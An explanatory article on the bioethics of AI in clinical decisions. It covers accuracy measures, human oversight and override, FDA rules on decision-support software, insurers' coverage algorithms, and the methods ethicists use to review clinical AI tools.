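# Bioethics of AI in clinical decisions: the work of ethicists, the limits of human oversight, and accountability

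## What does AI do in clinical decisions, and why do ethicists examine it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in clinical decisions is software that uses information about a patient to give a warning, suggest a likely diagnosis, propose a treatment or, occasionally, take an action. Hospitals, clinics and insurers use it. Bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and the life sciences, examine clinical AI for much the same reason they examine transplants or drug trials: other people's choices can help or injure a patient who usually has no way to check them.

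Most of this software is clinical decision support, which gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient. Clinicians first used computerised decision support in the 1980s, according to *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, an article on the ethics of these tools. Many early systems applied rules that people had written by hand. Newer ones mostly rely on machine learning, in which developers fit a program to many past cases and the program applies the patterns it finds to new patients.

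### Four kinds of system

A risk score estimates how likely a patient is to get worse or to have a particular condition. The Epic Deterioration Index, for example, runs inside a hospital's electronic health record and calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age. At the American hospital group RWJBarnabas Health (2026), the software updates each patient's score every 15 minutes. When a patient reaches the highest-risk category, it alerts the rapid response team, the critical care staff who go to patients in sudden decline. In the group's study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alerts, and the share of hospital stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%.

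Those figures come from the hospital group's own announcement and compare the periods before and after the alerts were introduced, so other changes in the hospitals could account for part of the fall. The group had also spent years training staff and adjusting how the alerts reached them, so the result reflects that work as well as the score. The announcement describes the system as "contributing to fewer deaths", but *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026), a summary of the study for physicians, reports only an association.

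An image reader analyses scans or photographs. The evidence here is better, because researchers in Sweden tested one for breast cancer screening in a large randomised trial called MASAI. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that in the trial, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious spots for them. This cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Interval cancers are those found between screening rounds after screening has missed them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which covers about 106,000 women, reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance,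 but the trial was designed to show that the AI-supported method was not meaningfully worse, and it did.

Language models that answer clinicians' questions are the newest kind of AI to reach everyday practice. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. OpenEvidence, the best-known medical example in the United States, answers a doctor's typed question with a summary of published research and links to the studies. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, citing NBC News, describes one physician who asked whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a medication, and another who used the tool to confirm that a spinal fracture called for a CT scan and not an X-ray. The tool sometimes gives inaccurate or incomplete answers, or overstates what a small study found.

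Its growth has been very fast. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports a study in the medical journal *JAMA* in which monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment and management. Some 70% of surgeons' questions were about something other than surgery, which is a reasonable use of a reference tool but also means that the person reading the answer is often outside the field where they would most easily spot a mistake. (OpenEvidence supplied the data, and three of the study's authors work for the company.)

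An agent carries out steps itself, while the other kinds of AI mostly give something to a clinician, who then acts. People often use the word for systems that plan and complete a long chain of tasks, but a narrower product can also act on its own. Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* describes a tool from the company Oxipit that writes the reports for normal chest X-rays and removes those images from the radiologists' worklist. (Hardian Health is a consultancy, and Oxipit is its client.) People regularly audit a sample of the reports, but if the tool wrongly reports an X-ray as normal and the image is not in the sample, a radiologist may never look at it.

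These kinds overlap. The deterioration score automatically triggers a call to a team, and the mammography software determines how many radiologists look at an image.

### How often is an alarm right?

Three measures describe the accuracy of any system that sorts patients into ill and well. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of well patients whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are ill, which is the number a clinician needs when the system flags a patient.

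People easily confuse sensitivity with positive predictive value, but the two can differ greatly. If 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 90 of them and wrongly flag 990 healthy patients, so its positive predictive value would be about 8%.

| | Ill | Well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
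| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system catches 90 of the 100 ill patients. It also raises a false alarm for 10% of the 9,900 well ones, which makes 990. So 90 of the 1,080 flagged patients are ill, or about 8%. More than nine alarms in ten are false, even though "90% accurate" would be a fair description of the system. In general, where *p* is the proportion of patients who are ill:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

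The formula shows why the same system can do well in one clinic and badly in another. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients were ill instead of 100, the system would produce 900 true alarms and 900 false ones, so half of its alarms would be correct.

When a disease is rare, the chance that an alarm is right depends mostly on specificity. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues found a sensitivity of 80.5% in the AI-supported group and 73.8% in the standard group, with a specificity of 98.5% in both. The AI-supported figures describe radiologists working with the software, not the software alone. Fewer than 1% of the women had breast cancer. Working back from the published numbers gives roughly 340 cancers found in the AI-supported group and 790 women recalled who did not have cancer, so about 30% of recalled women had the disease. An alarm was more than three times as likely to be right as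 in the invented example, where the disease was about as rare and sensitivity was higher, because the trial's specificity was higher.

For a given system, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the system raises an alarm at a lower score, it will miss fewer ill patients but frighten more healthy ones. A hospital can use statistics to estimate how many errors of each kind to expect at each setting. How many needless biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis is a different kind of question, which bioethicists work on.

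### The four principles, and the people who apply them

The most widely taught framework in bioethics consists of four principles, which the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979). Respect for autonomy means that patients with the capacity to decide should be able to make informed choices about their own care. Beneficence is the duty to act for the patient's good, and non-maleficence is the duty not to cause harm. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, burdens and risks.

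Clinical AI raises questions of autonomy, benefit, harm and justice. The Hastings Center's *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from an American bioethics institute, discusses software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Patients may learn too little about what happens to the recording to give meaningful consent, which limits their autonomy. The software may reduce clinicians' paperwork and let them pay more attention to the patient, but it may also add plausible but false information to the record. If it misinterprets people with speech impediments or unfamiliar accents more often than others, their records will be worse, which is a problem of justice even if the average note improves.

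Some writers on AI think four principles are too few. AI4People, a European initiative on AI ethics, kept the four and added explicability, which means being able to understand how a system works and to say who is accountable for it. None of these lists settles what to do when principles conflict. Beauchamp and Childress leave that to judgment, and *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that telling clinicians to "balance" principles gives them very little to reason with.

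Several kinds of people and bodies do this work. A clinical ethicist is trained to analyse moral questions in patient care and to advise staff, patients and institutions on them. For example, when a family wants to continue life support and the doctors think it is doing harm, the ethicist may talk to everyone involved, work out what they actually disagree about, and recommend what to do. A hospital ethics committee is a standing group, typically of doctors, nurses and others such as chaplains, lawyers or members of the public. It discusses difficult cases, helps write hospital policy and teaches staff.

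A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews proposed studies on human participants. It assesses whether the risks are reasonable and the consent process is sound, and it can require changes or refuse approval. A trial such as MASAI needs this approval before it enrols anyone.

### Review and override

Human oversight means any arrangement by which a person can check, correct or stop an AI system. Under prior review, a clinician approves each output before it takes effect. Under retrospective review, a clinician checks some or all outputs afterwards, as with the sampled audits of the chest X-ray tool. Prior review can stop an error before it reaches the patient, but a clinician must spend time on every output. Retrospective review takes less time and can reveal a pattern of errors, but it may come too late to help the patients already affected.

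*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities to the European Union's AI law, calls for oversight staff who have the authority and the technical means to adapt or deactivate a system.

An override is a clinician's decision to depart from the system's output. If clinicians could not realistically override the output, their prior review would be only a formality. Even clinicians who are free to override may not do so because of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite other available evidence against it.

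### The thyroid case

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in the British medical journal *The BMJ* in May 2026, opens with an imagined but ordinary appointment. An endocrinologist (a specialist in hormones and glands) examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound, finds a nodule (a lump in the gland), and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer.

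The clinician could accept the tool's output, which would normally lead to a biopsy. If the nodule is a cyst, the patient undergoes unnecessary and possibly harmful care. The clinician could instead override the output, but would then have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool is right, the patient's cancer is treated late and the clinician may be legally liable for the delay.

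The tool in the story is realistic. Researchers have already run a clinical trial of AI in thyroid ultrasound. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on that trial, points out that the accuracy of thyroid ultrasound varies a great deal with the experience and technique of the person holding the probe, so the endocrinologist's confidence doesn't settle the matter either.

Background rates help somewhat. Fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, according to Moorthy (2026), in *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, and most of the malignant ones are tiny, slow-growing cancers that rarely affect how long a patient lives. If the tool had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a full 10% of nodules were cancer, half of its alarms would still be false. The scan also points to a cyst, so on these invented numbers an override looks quite reasonable. But a mistaken override exposes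 the clinician to blame as well as harming the patient, whereas a needless biopsy harms only the patient, so even a doubtful clinician has a reason to go along with the machine.

The endocrinologist would benefit from knowing how well the tool actually performs on patients like this one, so it matters who evaluates it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, while the risk scores in emergency departments are often local products that no regulator has examined, and the language models in primary care are often general-purpose and unregulated. One exception is a risk score for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in May 2026, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026), but the published claim that it cut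 deaths by nearly 20% comes from the university that developed it.

The evidence for language models is thinner than their popularity suggests. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, note that most testing uses hypothetical or exam-style questions, so they built their evaluation from 620 questions physicians had actually asked. Published evaluations of OpenEvidence conflict. Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026) mentions a favourable study of five cases from the Mayo Clinic, an investor in the company, and a paper in which general-purpose models did better on clinical benchmarks.

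In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist formally makes the decision. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend prior review, in which clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. But the endocrinologist needs a special justification only for disagreeing with the tool, so the tool's flag has some influence on the decision before the endocrinologist makes it.

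Someone has to answer for a clinical decision that goes wrong. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that current practice shifts this burden from developers to doctors. An endocrinologist who uses an AI tool to help judge whether a patient's lump is cancer makes the final decision, but did not build the tool and may not have chosen to adopt it. The company that sold the tool and the hospital that bought it are not present at the consultation.

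## When does an AI system advise, and when does it decide?

An AI system is advisory if a clinician weighs its output before deciding, and determinative if its output settles what happens to the patient. The thyroid tool looks advisory because the endocrinologist can reject its flag. The chest X-ray tool looks determinative because it files its own reports on normal images without needing a radiologist's approval.

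Those labels describe how the makers designed the two systems, but a system designed to be advisory can be determinative in use. If the endocrinologists at a hospital ordered a biopsy every time the thyroid tool raised a flag, the flag would determine who gets a biopsy.

Regulators mostly go by design, which they can examine before a product is on sale. For a patient, use matters more.

### The four criteria in US law

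American law generally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which may need the FDA's permission before anyone can sell it. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that monitors the body.
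2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses and test results or published guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

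The first criterion concerns the input data. The thyroid tool fails it because it analyses an ultrasound image, and would fail even if its makers worded every output as a suggestion. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor count as a pattern, so software that analyses those readings is a device. Much software that clearly only advises is therefore still regulated.

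The fourth criterion bears much more directly on the difference between advising and deciding. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by naming the intended users and patients, listing the inputs, and explaining in plain language how they built and tested the software. Clinicians should be able to tell whether the patients in the underlying data resemble their own. For each patient, the output should also show which relevant information is missing or unknown.

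In its examples, the agency passes a program that gives a doctor a ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs, along with the full studies behind the ranking, a note on how strong each study is, and the studies that best match the patient. It fails another program that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the written report and the rest of the record. Although the developers trained this program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and the doctor has plenty of time to think, it fails because the doctor can't see which facts from the record it used, how varied the training cases were, or which variables mattered most for this patient.

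So a large dataset and an unhurried doctor are not enough. But a program can meet the criterion even if most of its users never look at the studies, because the criterion is about what the software is intended to make possible.

Language models fit the criterion badly. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"*, an article on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that the real basis of a model's answer is a series of internal probabilities that no clinician could usefully inspect. A clinician can ask the model for an explanation, but that is also generated text and may not match how the model reached the answer. A model may also cite a real study for a claim that the study does not support. The clinician can at least check the study, but doing that for every answer would take up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

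### What changed in January 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the third criterion strictly. To meet it, software had to offer a list of options. A program counted as a device if it gave one specific answer, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or was meant for time-critical decisions.

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic for a doctor to consider, based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

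This change is narrower than it sounds. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that a program with a single output still fails the third criterion, and the FDA has merely chosen not to act. The agency's text confirms this. Developers get the same result for now, but the FDA could reverse its choice without any change in the law.

The FDA moved its restriction on time-critical software from the third criterion to the fourth, though some accounts say the agency dropped it. The FDA reasoned that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The January 6 text still mentioned the restriction under the third criterion, which the National Law Review suspected was an oversight, and the FDA deleted leftover wording in a corrected version on January 29.

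In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can benefit from the new discretion, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA classifies sepsis alarms as devices, along with software that checks hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of decline and alerts staff. This software closely resembles the deterioration alerts at RWJBarnabas.

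The best argument for the January change is that the old rule could make software worse. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises on FDA matters, describes the complaint that developers had to "engineer artificial choice" even where guidelines pointed to one best treatment. If one antibiotic is right and the software lists three, the doctor has to read past two bad options and has no better grounds for choosing. A single recommendation with its reasons attached may be easier to check than a list.

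King & Spalding also objected on legal grounds. In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* (2022), the firm argued that the FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that Congress never wrote. The law uses the plural "recommendations", but that is a weak reason to require a list every time.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define how a developer should judge that only one recommendation is "clinically appropriate". KevinMD's *FDA loosens AI oversight* (2026), an opinion piece on a site for physicians, warns that commercial pressure will push developers to interpret the phrase generously.

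One of the FDA's examples suggests that the worry is justified. The agency would exercise discretion over a program that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single recommended pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spine surgeon. Doctors could reasonably disagree about many of those patients. The doctor often has to work out whether only one option is appropriate, and a doctor who sees one option may not realise that the software has already made that decision.

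In *Analyzing This Week's Federal Healthcare AI Announcements*, Ranji, a hospital physician who directs a centre for better diagnosis, observes that the exempt examples include recommending antibiotics and choosing intravenous fluids, which can be urgent in hospital. The FDA did not explain when a decision becomes time-critical, so developers have some discretion here too.

The practical effect is less certain. Covington sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect that many generative tools that would probably have needed FDA sign-off could now reach clinics without it. The two views are compatible, since a small change in the regulatory threshold matters a great deal if many products are close to it. The guidance never directly addresses AI, so nobody outside the agency can be confident about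 how it would classify a medical chatbot for doctors. The FDA also issued the revision without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size.

### A scale instead of a line

In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA suggested a more graduated approach to these devices. The agency stresses that the paper changes no policy. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

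The paper places each function on a grid, with one axis for how much the function does and the other for how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four positions on the activity axis: giving information, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A score for future heart disease gives information, while a strongly worded recommendation to go to the emergency department directs an action. A chatbot that renews prescriptions, as one began doing in a Utah pilot in January 2026, takes the action itself.

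On this grid an autonomous system is not always riskier than one that only informs. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA rates advice on whether to seek emergency care for chest pain as high in risk, although the software only gives information. It rates autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. (Innolitics sells regulatory services to makers of such devices.)

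The most useful idea in Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) is that some outputs are more directive than others. The paper explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make it less so. This approach considers more than wording, but the FDA would still be judging the product rather than measuring how often people at a particular clinic follow it.

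European device law has the same limitation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes that the law uses the maker's stated purpose to separate software that "informs" a decision from software that "drives" it, even though the software's actual influence depends on how people behave.

NarxCare, an American tool, produces a proprietary score meant to indicate a patient's risk from opioids. *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* reports that the tool has bypassed FDA review because it makes no explicit treatment recommendation, yet there are growing reports of doctors denying patients pain treatment because of its flags. These reports don't show how common the problem is. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* sensibly says that developers should expect medical device rules to apply to any score that works as a "do not prescribe" gate.

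### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court faced a similar problem with credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Explicit consent is one exception, but people who consent can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The rules are stricter when the decision uses health data.

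SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sends them to lenders. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The company told her the score and the general method but kept the details secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected that argument. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

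The judges also worried about a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could ask the bank to explain its refusal, but the bank usually wouldn't know how the score worked. SCHUFA would know but would have no duty under these rules to tell her.

The same reasoning could apply to a hospital that buys a risk score from a company and follows it almost every time. But the ruling was about credit, and the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Clinicians also tend to have more information than a loan officer, who may see little besides a score and so have no basis for disagreeing with it. The endocrinologist has examined the patient and looked at the scan, and can disagree with the flag based on those findings.

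### Insurers' coverage algorithms

The sharpest dispute over who decides concerns American health insurers. An insurer may refuse to pay for care that it considers medically unnecessary, and some insurers use software when making that judgment. Although the software doesn't treat patients, a refusal can end a patient's care just as a doctor's order can.

The best-known case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients' families filed in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, sets out the allegations. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, then stopped after an algorithm called nH Predict determined that his rehabilitation was complete.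 His family paid for nearly a year of further care, until he died.

The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. According to internal documents described in the newsletter, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Employees who missed the target risked discipline.

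UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and defends it as an advisory tool. The company has described it as a guide that helps staff, families and care providers plan what a patient will need, and maintains that coverage decisions rest on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

The lawsuit's most widely repeated claim, that the tool has a 90% error rate, is based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Patients with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the figure does not show that 90% of all denials were wrong. Together, the two percentages imply that appeals corrected about 0.18% of denials. If even a modest share of the rest were mistaken, appeals were a very poor safeguard.

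Wider figures show a similar but less extreme pattern. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's insurance for older people, denied 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. About 12% of those denials were appealed, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded, so roughly a tenth of all denials were reversed.

The dispute over Cigna's PxDx system is about speed. PxDx compares the procedure on a claim with the diagnosis and picks out claims where the two do not match Cigna's rules. Patients allege that Cigna's doctors then denied these claims in batches, about one a second. Cigna replies that PxDx is simple sorting technology and not AI, that it speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap services, and that it denies nobody care because the review comes after treatment. The last point is fair, but the patient may still be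 left with the bill.

Neither court has ruled on whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 the Minnesota court dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a similar suit. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on October 30, 2026, Cigna members asked a federal court in California to let them sue as a class of 3 million.

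California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide whether care is medically necessary. Any tool the insurer uses must also take account of the individual patient's history and circumstances, not just data about groups.

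A rule that a clinician must decide would not, on its own, do much about the conduct alleged against Cigna, where doctors did sign the denials. The requirement to consider the individual patient would help more, since it is hard to see how a doctor could meet it in one second. The law would also have done little for Lokken, even if he had lived in California, because Medicare Advantage plans are subject mainly to federal rules.

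### A test for telling them apart

Five questions help to show whether a system is advising or deciding in a given place:

- **Time:** does the clinician have long enough to consider the output before acting on it?
- **Information:** does the clinician know anything relevant besides the output, and can they see what the output rests on?
- **Authority:** may the clinician depart from it without someone else's permission?
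- **Cost of override:** what does departing cost the clinician in paperwork, delay, blame or pay?
- **Rate of departure:** how often do clinicians actually depart from it?

The last question matters because clinicians can follow every output even when the answers to the first four are good. But a low rate of departure may mean either that clinicians have stopped thinking or that the system is usually right. To interpret the rate, a hospital also needs an estimate of how often the system is wrong.

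Suppose that a proportion *e* of outputs are wrong and clinicians depart from a proportion *d* of outputs, where *d* is smaller than *e*. Even if every departure is justified, then:

share of errors that clinicians correct ≤ *d* ÷ *e*

In the earlier example with invented figures, half of the thyroid tool's flags are false. If it raised 1,800 flags, 900 would be false alarms. If endocrinologists overrode 5% of all flags, they would correct at most 90 false alarms, a tenth of the total, and at least 810 patients would have needless biopsies.

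The thyroid tool does fairly well on the other questions. A nodule is rarely an emergency, so the endocrinologist has time to weigh the tool's flag against the scan and their own examination, and they have the authority to reject it. But overriding the flag brings extra paperwork and possible blame. The tool is designed to advise, and whether it remains advisory in a particular clinic depends largely on how heavy that burden is.

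nH Predict, if the allegations are true, comes out very differently. Time hardly matters, because an employee with a whole afternoon to think would still have faced the target. Information about the patient was available from the doctors and therapists treating them, but it was of little use to an employee who could not act on it. On a predicted stay of 20 days, a margin of 1% is about five hours. Even if the target applied to an average over many patients, a longer stay for one would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. The threat of discipline made departures costly, and the target itself was a limit on how far employees could depart. On those facts the system was determinative, even if a person signed every denial.

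The court will have to establish whether those were the facts. Internal records comparing predicted days with days actually covered would show it. A hospital could collect similar records for its thyroid tool by comparing flags with biopsies.

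## What do ethicists examine in a clinical AI system, and by what method?

Ethicists have developed several methods for examining whether developers trained the thyroid tool to look for the right thing, whether they set its alarm at a sensible level, and whether the hospital should have bought it. The hospital could use its records of flags and biopsies to work out how often its endocrinologists follow the tool, but it could not settle these questions from those records. Most of the methods draw on the four principles of bioethics, but they also involve a good deal of technical detail, because developers make moral choices when they decide what a system predicts and how high a score sets off an alarm.

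### Reviewing each stage of development

Char, Abràmoff and Feudtner (2020), in *Identifying Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning Healthcare Applications*, follow a system from the first idea to everyday use and list questions to ask at each stage. A hospital that buys a finished product inherits every earlier decision about it, so the reviewers have to examine those decisions as well as how the product will be used.

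At the conception stage, developers should state what the system is for, who stands to profit from it, and whether it assists clinicians or acts without them. They should also disclose whether the software stays fixed after sale or keeps learning from new patients' data, since a changing system is harder to evaluate.

At the development stage, ethicists mostly ask about data. One danger is a self-fulfilling prediction. Suppose doctors usually stop treating patients with a certain severe injury. Nearly all of those patients die, so a model trained on their records will classify the injury as almost always fatal. Doctors who trust the model will then stop treatment even more often, and nobody will find out whether some patients could have survived.

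During calibration, developers trade one kind of error against another. Besides sensitivity and specificity, Char and colleagues look at "determinability", which is how often the system can give a useful answer. This matters because a system that gives no answer in difficult cases can look very accurate on the rest.

The system's accuracy usually falls once a hospital starts using it, because real data are messier than test data. Accuracy may fall further as patients and treatments change. People may also use the system in new ways. For example, a hospital could use a program that predicts deaths as a way to limit spending, or a patient who passes an AI check for diabetic eye disease may assume that their eyes are otherwise healthy.

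The list helps reviewers avoid fixating on a single problem, as Char and colleagues think many computer scientists have done with statistical fairness. But much of it concerns things that nobody opposes, such as accuracy and regular inspection, and achieving those is mainly an engineering problem. The method also stops early. Its creators acknowledge that it identifies ethical concerns without resolving the trade-offs between them or settling who is responsible for what. (Abràmoff founded and runs Digital Diagnostics, which makes an autonomous AI test for diabetic eye disease.)

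### Stanford's test of usefulness

*Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) describes how Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital group, assesses whether AI tools are "fair, useful and reliable models" (FURM) before adopting them. Reviewers look for conflicts between the values of the people the tool would affect, simulate how much good it would do, project its costs, check that it would work with the hospital's computers, and plan how to monitor it.

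The simulation is the most distinctive part. The Stanford team reasons that a tool's benefit depends on its output, the rule staff follow in response, and how many staff are free to act. If a tool correctly flags 40 patients a day and the response team can see only 10, the other 30 gain nothing from it, however accurate it is, though a larger team might help them.

Two of the first six tools the team reported on moved on to planning and implementation. This suggests the assessment is more than a formality, although six is a small number and a tool can stall for reasons unrelated to ethics.

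### The Oxford risk categories

Some AI models are opaque, meaning that the people using them cannot follow how they get from input to output. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu propose a method by which hospitals would judge such a model by the risk of introducing it rather than by whether anyone can interpret it.

The hospital first checks that there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool. It then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles, such as biased data or software that doesn't fit existing equipment. Next it estimates the risk:

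risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

Uncertainty here is 1 divided by confidence, which runs from 0 to 1. If the hospital's confidence in its estimates is 0.5, the calculated risk doubles.

Allen and colleagues use the same formula for expected benefit, which is a flaw because a benefit supported by poor evidence would count for more than an equally large and likely benefit supported by good evidence. A cautious hospital would want the opposite. The formula works better as a reminder of what to consider than as a calculation.

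The result places the tool in one of three categories.

| Category | Departure from current practice | What the hospital should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard use | None that adds risk | Introduce it directly, then monitor it with little human oversight | Drafting discharge summaries |
| Innovative use | Moderate | Get approval from a research ethics committee, have people check outputs, and compare the tool with current practice | Ranking emergency patients by urgency |
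| Experimental use | Large | Get the same approval, have people check outputs, and begin with early studies of safety and usefulness | Choosing embryos for IVF |

In every category, the hospital also considers whether the tool is worth its cost and, if patients will interact with it directly, whether they consent.

Allen and colleagues demonstrate the method on Consent-GPT, a proposed language model that would talk to patients in the weeks before surgery and seek their informed consent. They think the scientific case looks good, partly because a randomised trial found that language models could explain clinical information about as well as doctors. The tool would need little new equipment because patients could use their own phones. But it might give false information about the risks of an operation, and it might not notice that a patient is confused or under pressure from a relative. A persuasive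 model could also steer patients towards a choice.

The ethicists classify Consent-GPT as an innovative use and think its benefits would probably outweigh its risks. A research ethics committee would have to approve it, and a study would compare it with ordinary consent conversations. At first, the surgeon would review the patient's consent after every conversation. Later, staff might review only the conversations that the model, a clinician or the patient flagged as difficult. Patients could always choose to talk to a person.

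That later stage is the weakest part of the plan. A patient who doesn't realize they have misunderstood the operation is unlikely to flag the conversation, and the model may not have detected the misunderstanding either.

The categories are also fairly loose, because Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between them. They list AI analysis of diagnostic images as a standard use, so a hospital could introduce the thyroid tool with audits but without consulting an ethics committee. They class a system for allocating donated livers as innovative rather than experimental, even though they describe its errors as a matter of life and death. Another hospital could reasonably classify either system differently.

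### What should the system predict?

The target is what a system learns to predict. The information clinicians want is often missing from the data, so developers choose something similar that was recorded.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, showed how much harm this choice can do. They studied a commercial system that American health organisations used to select patients with complex illnesses for extra help. The help was meant for the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the developers had trained the system to predict how much each patient's care would cost, assuming that sicker patients would cost more.

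The system did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system had spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. At the score for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. The researchers calculated that removing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

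Testing the system's accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the system did what its developers had trained it to do. To find it, someone had to ask whether cost was an acceptable substitute for need. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, the disparity fell by 84%.

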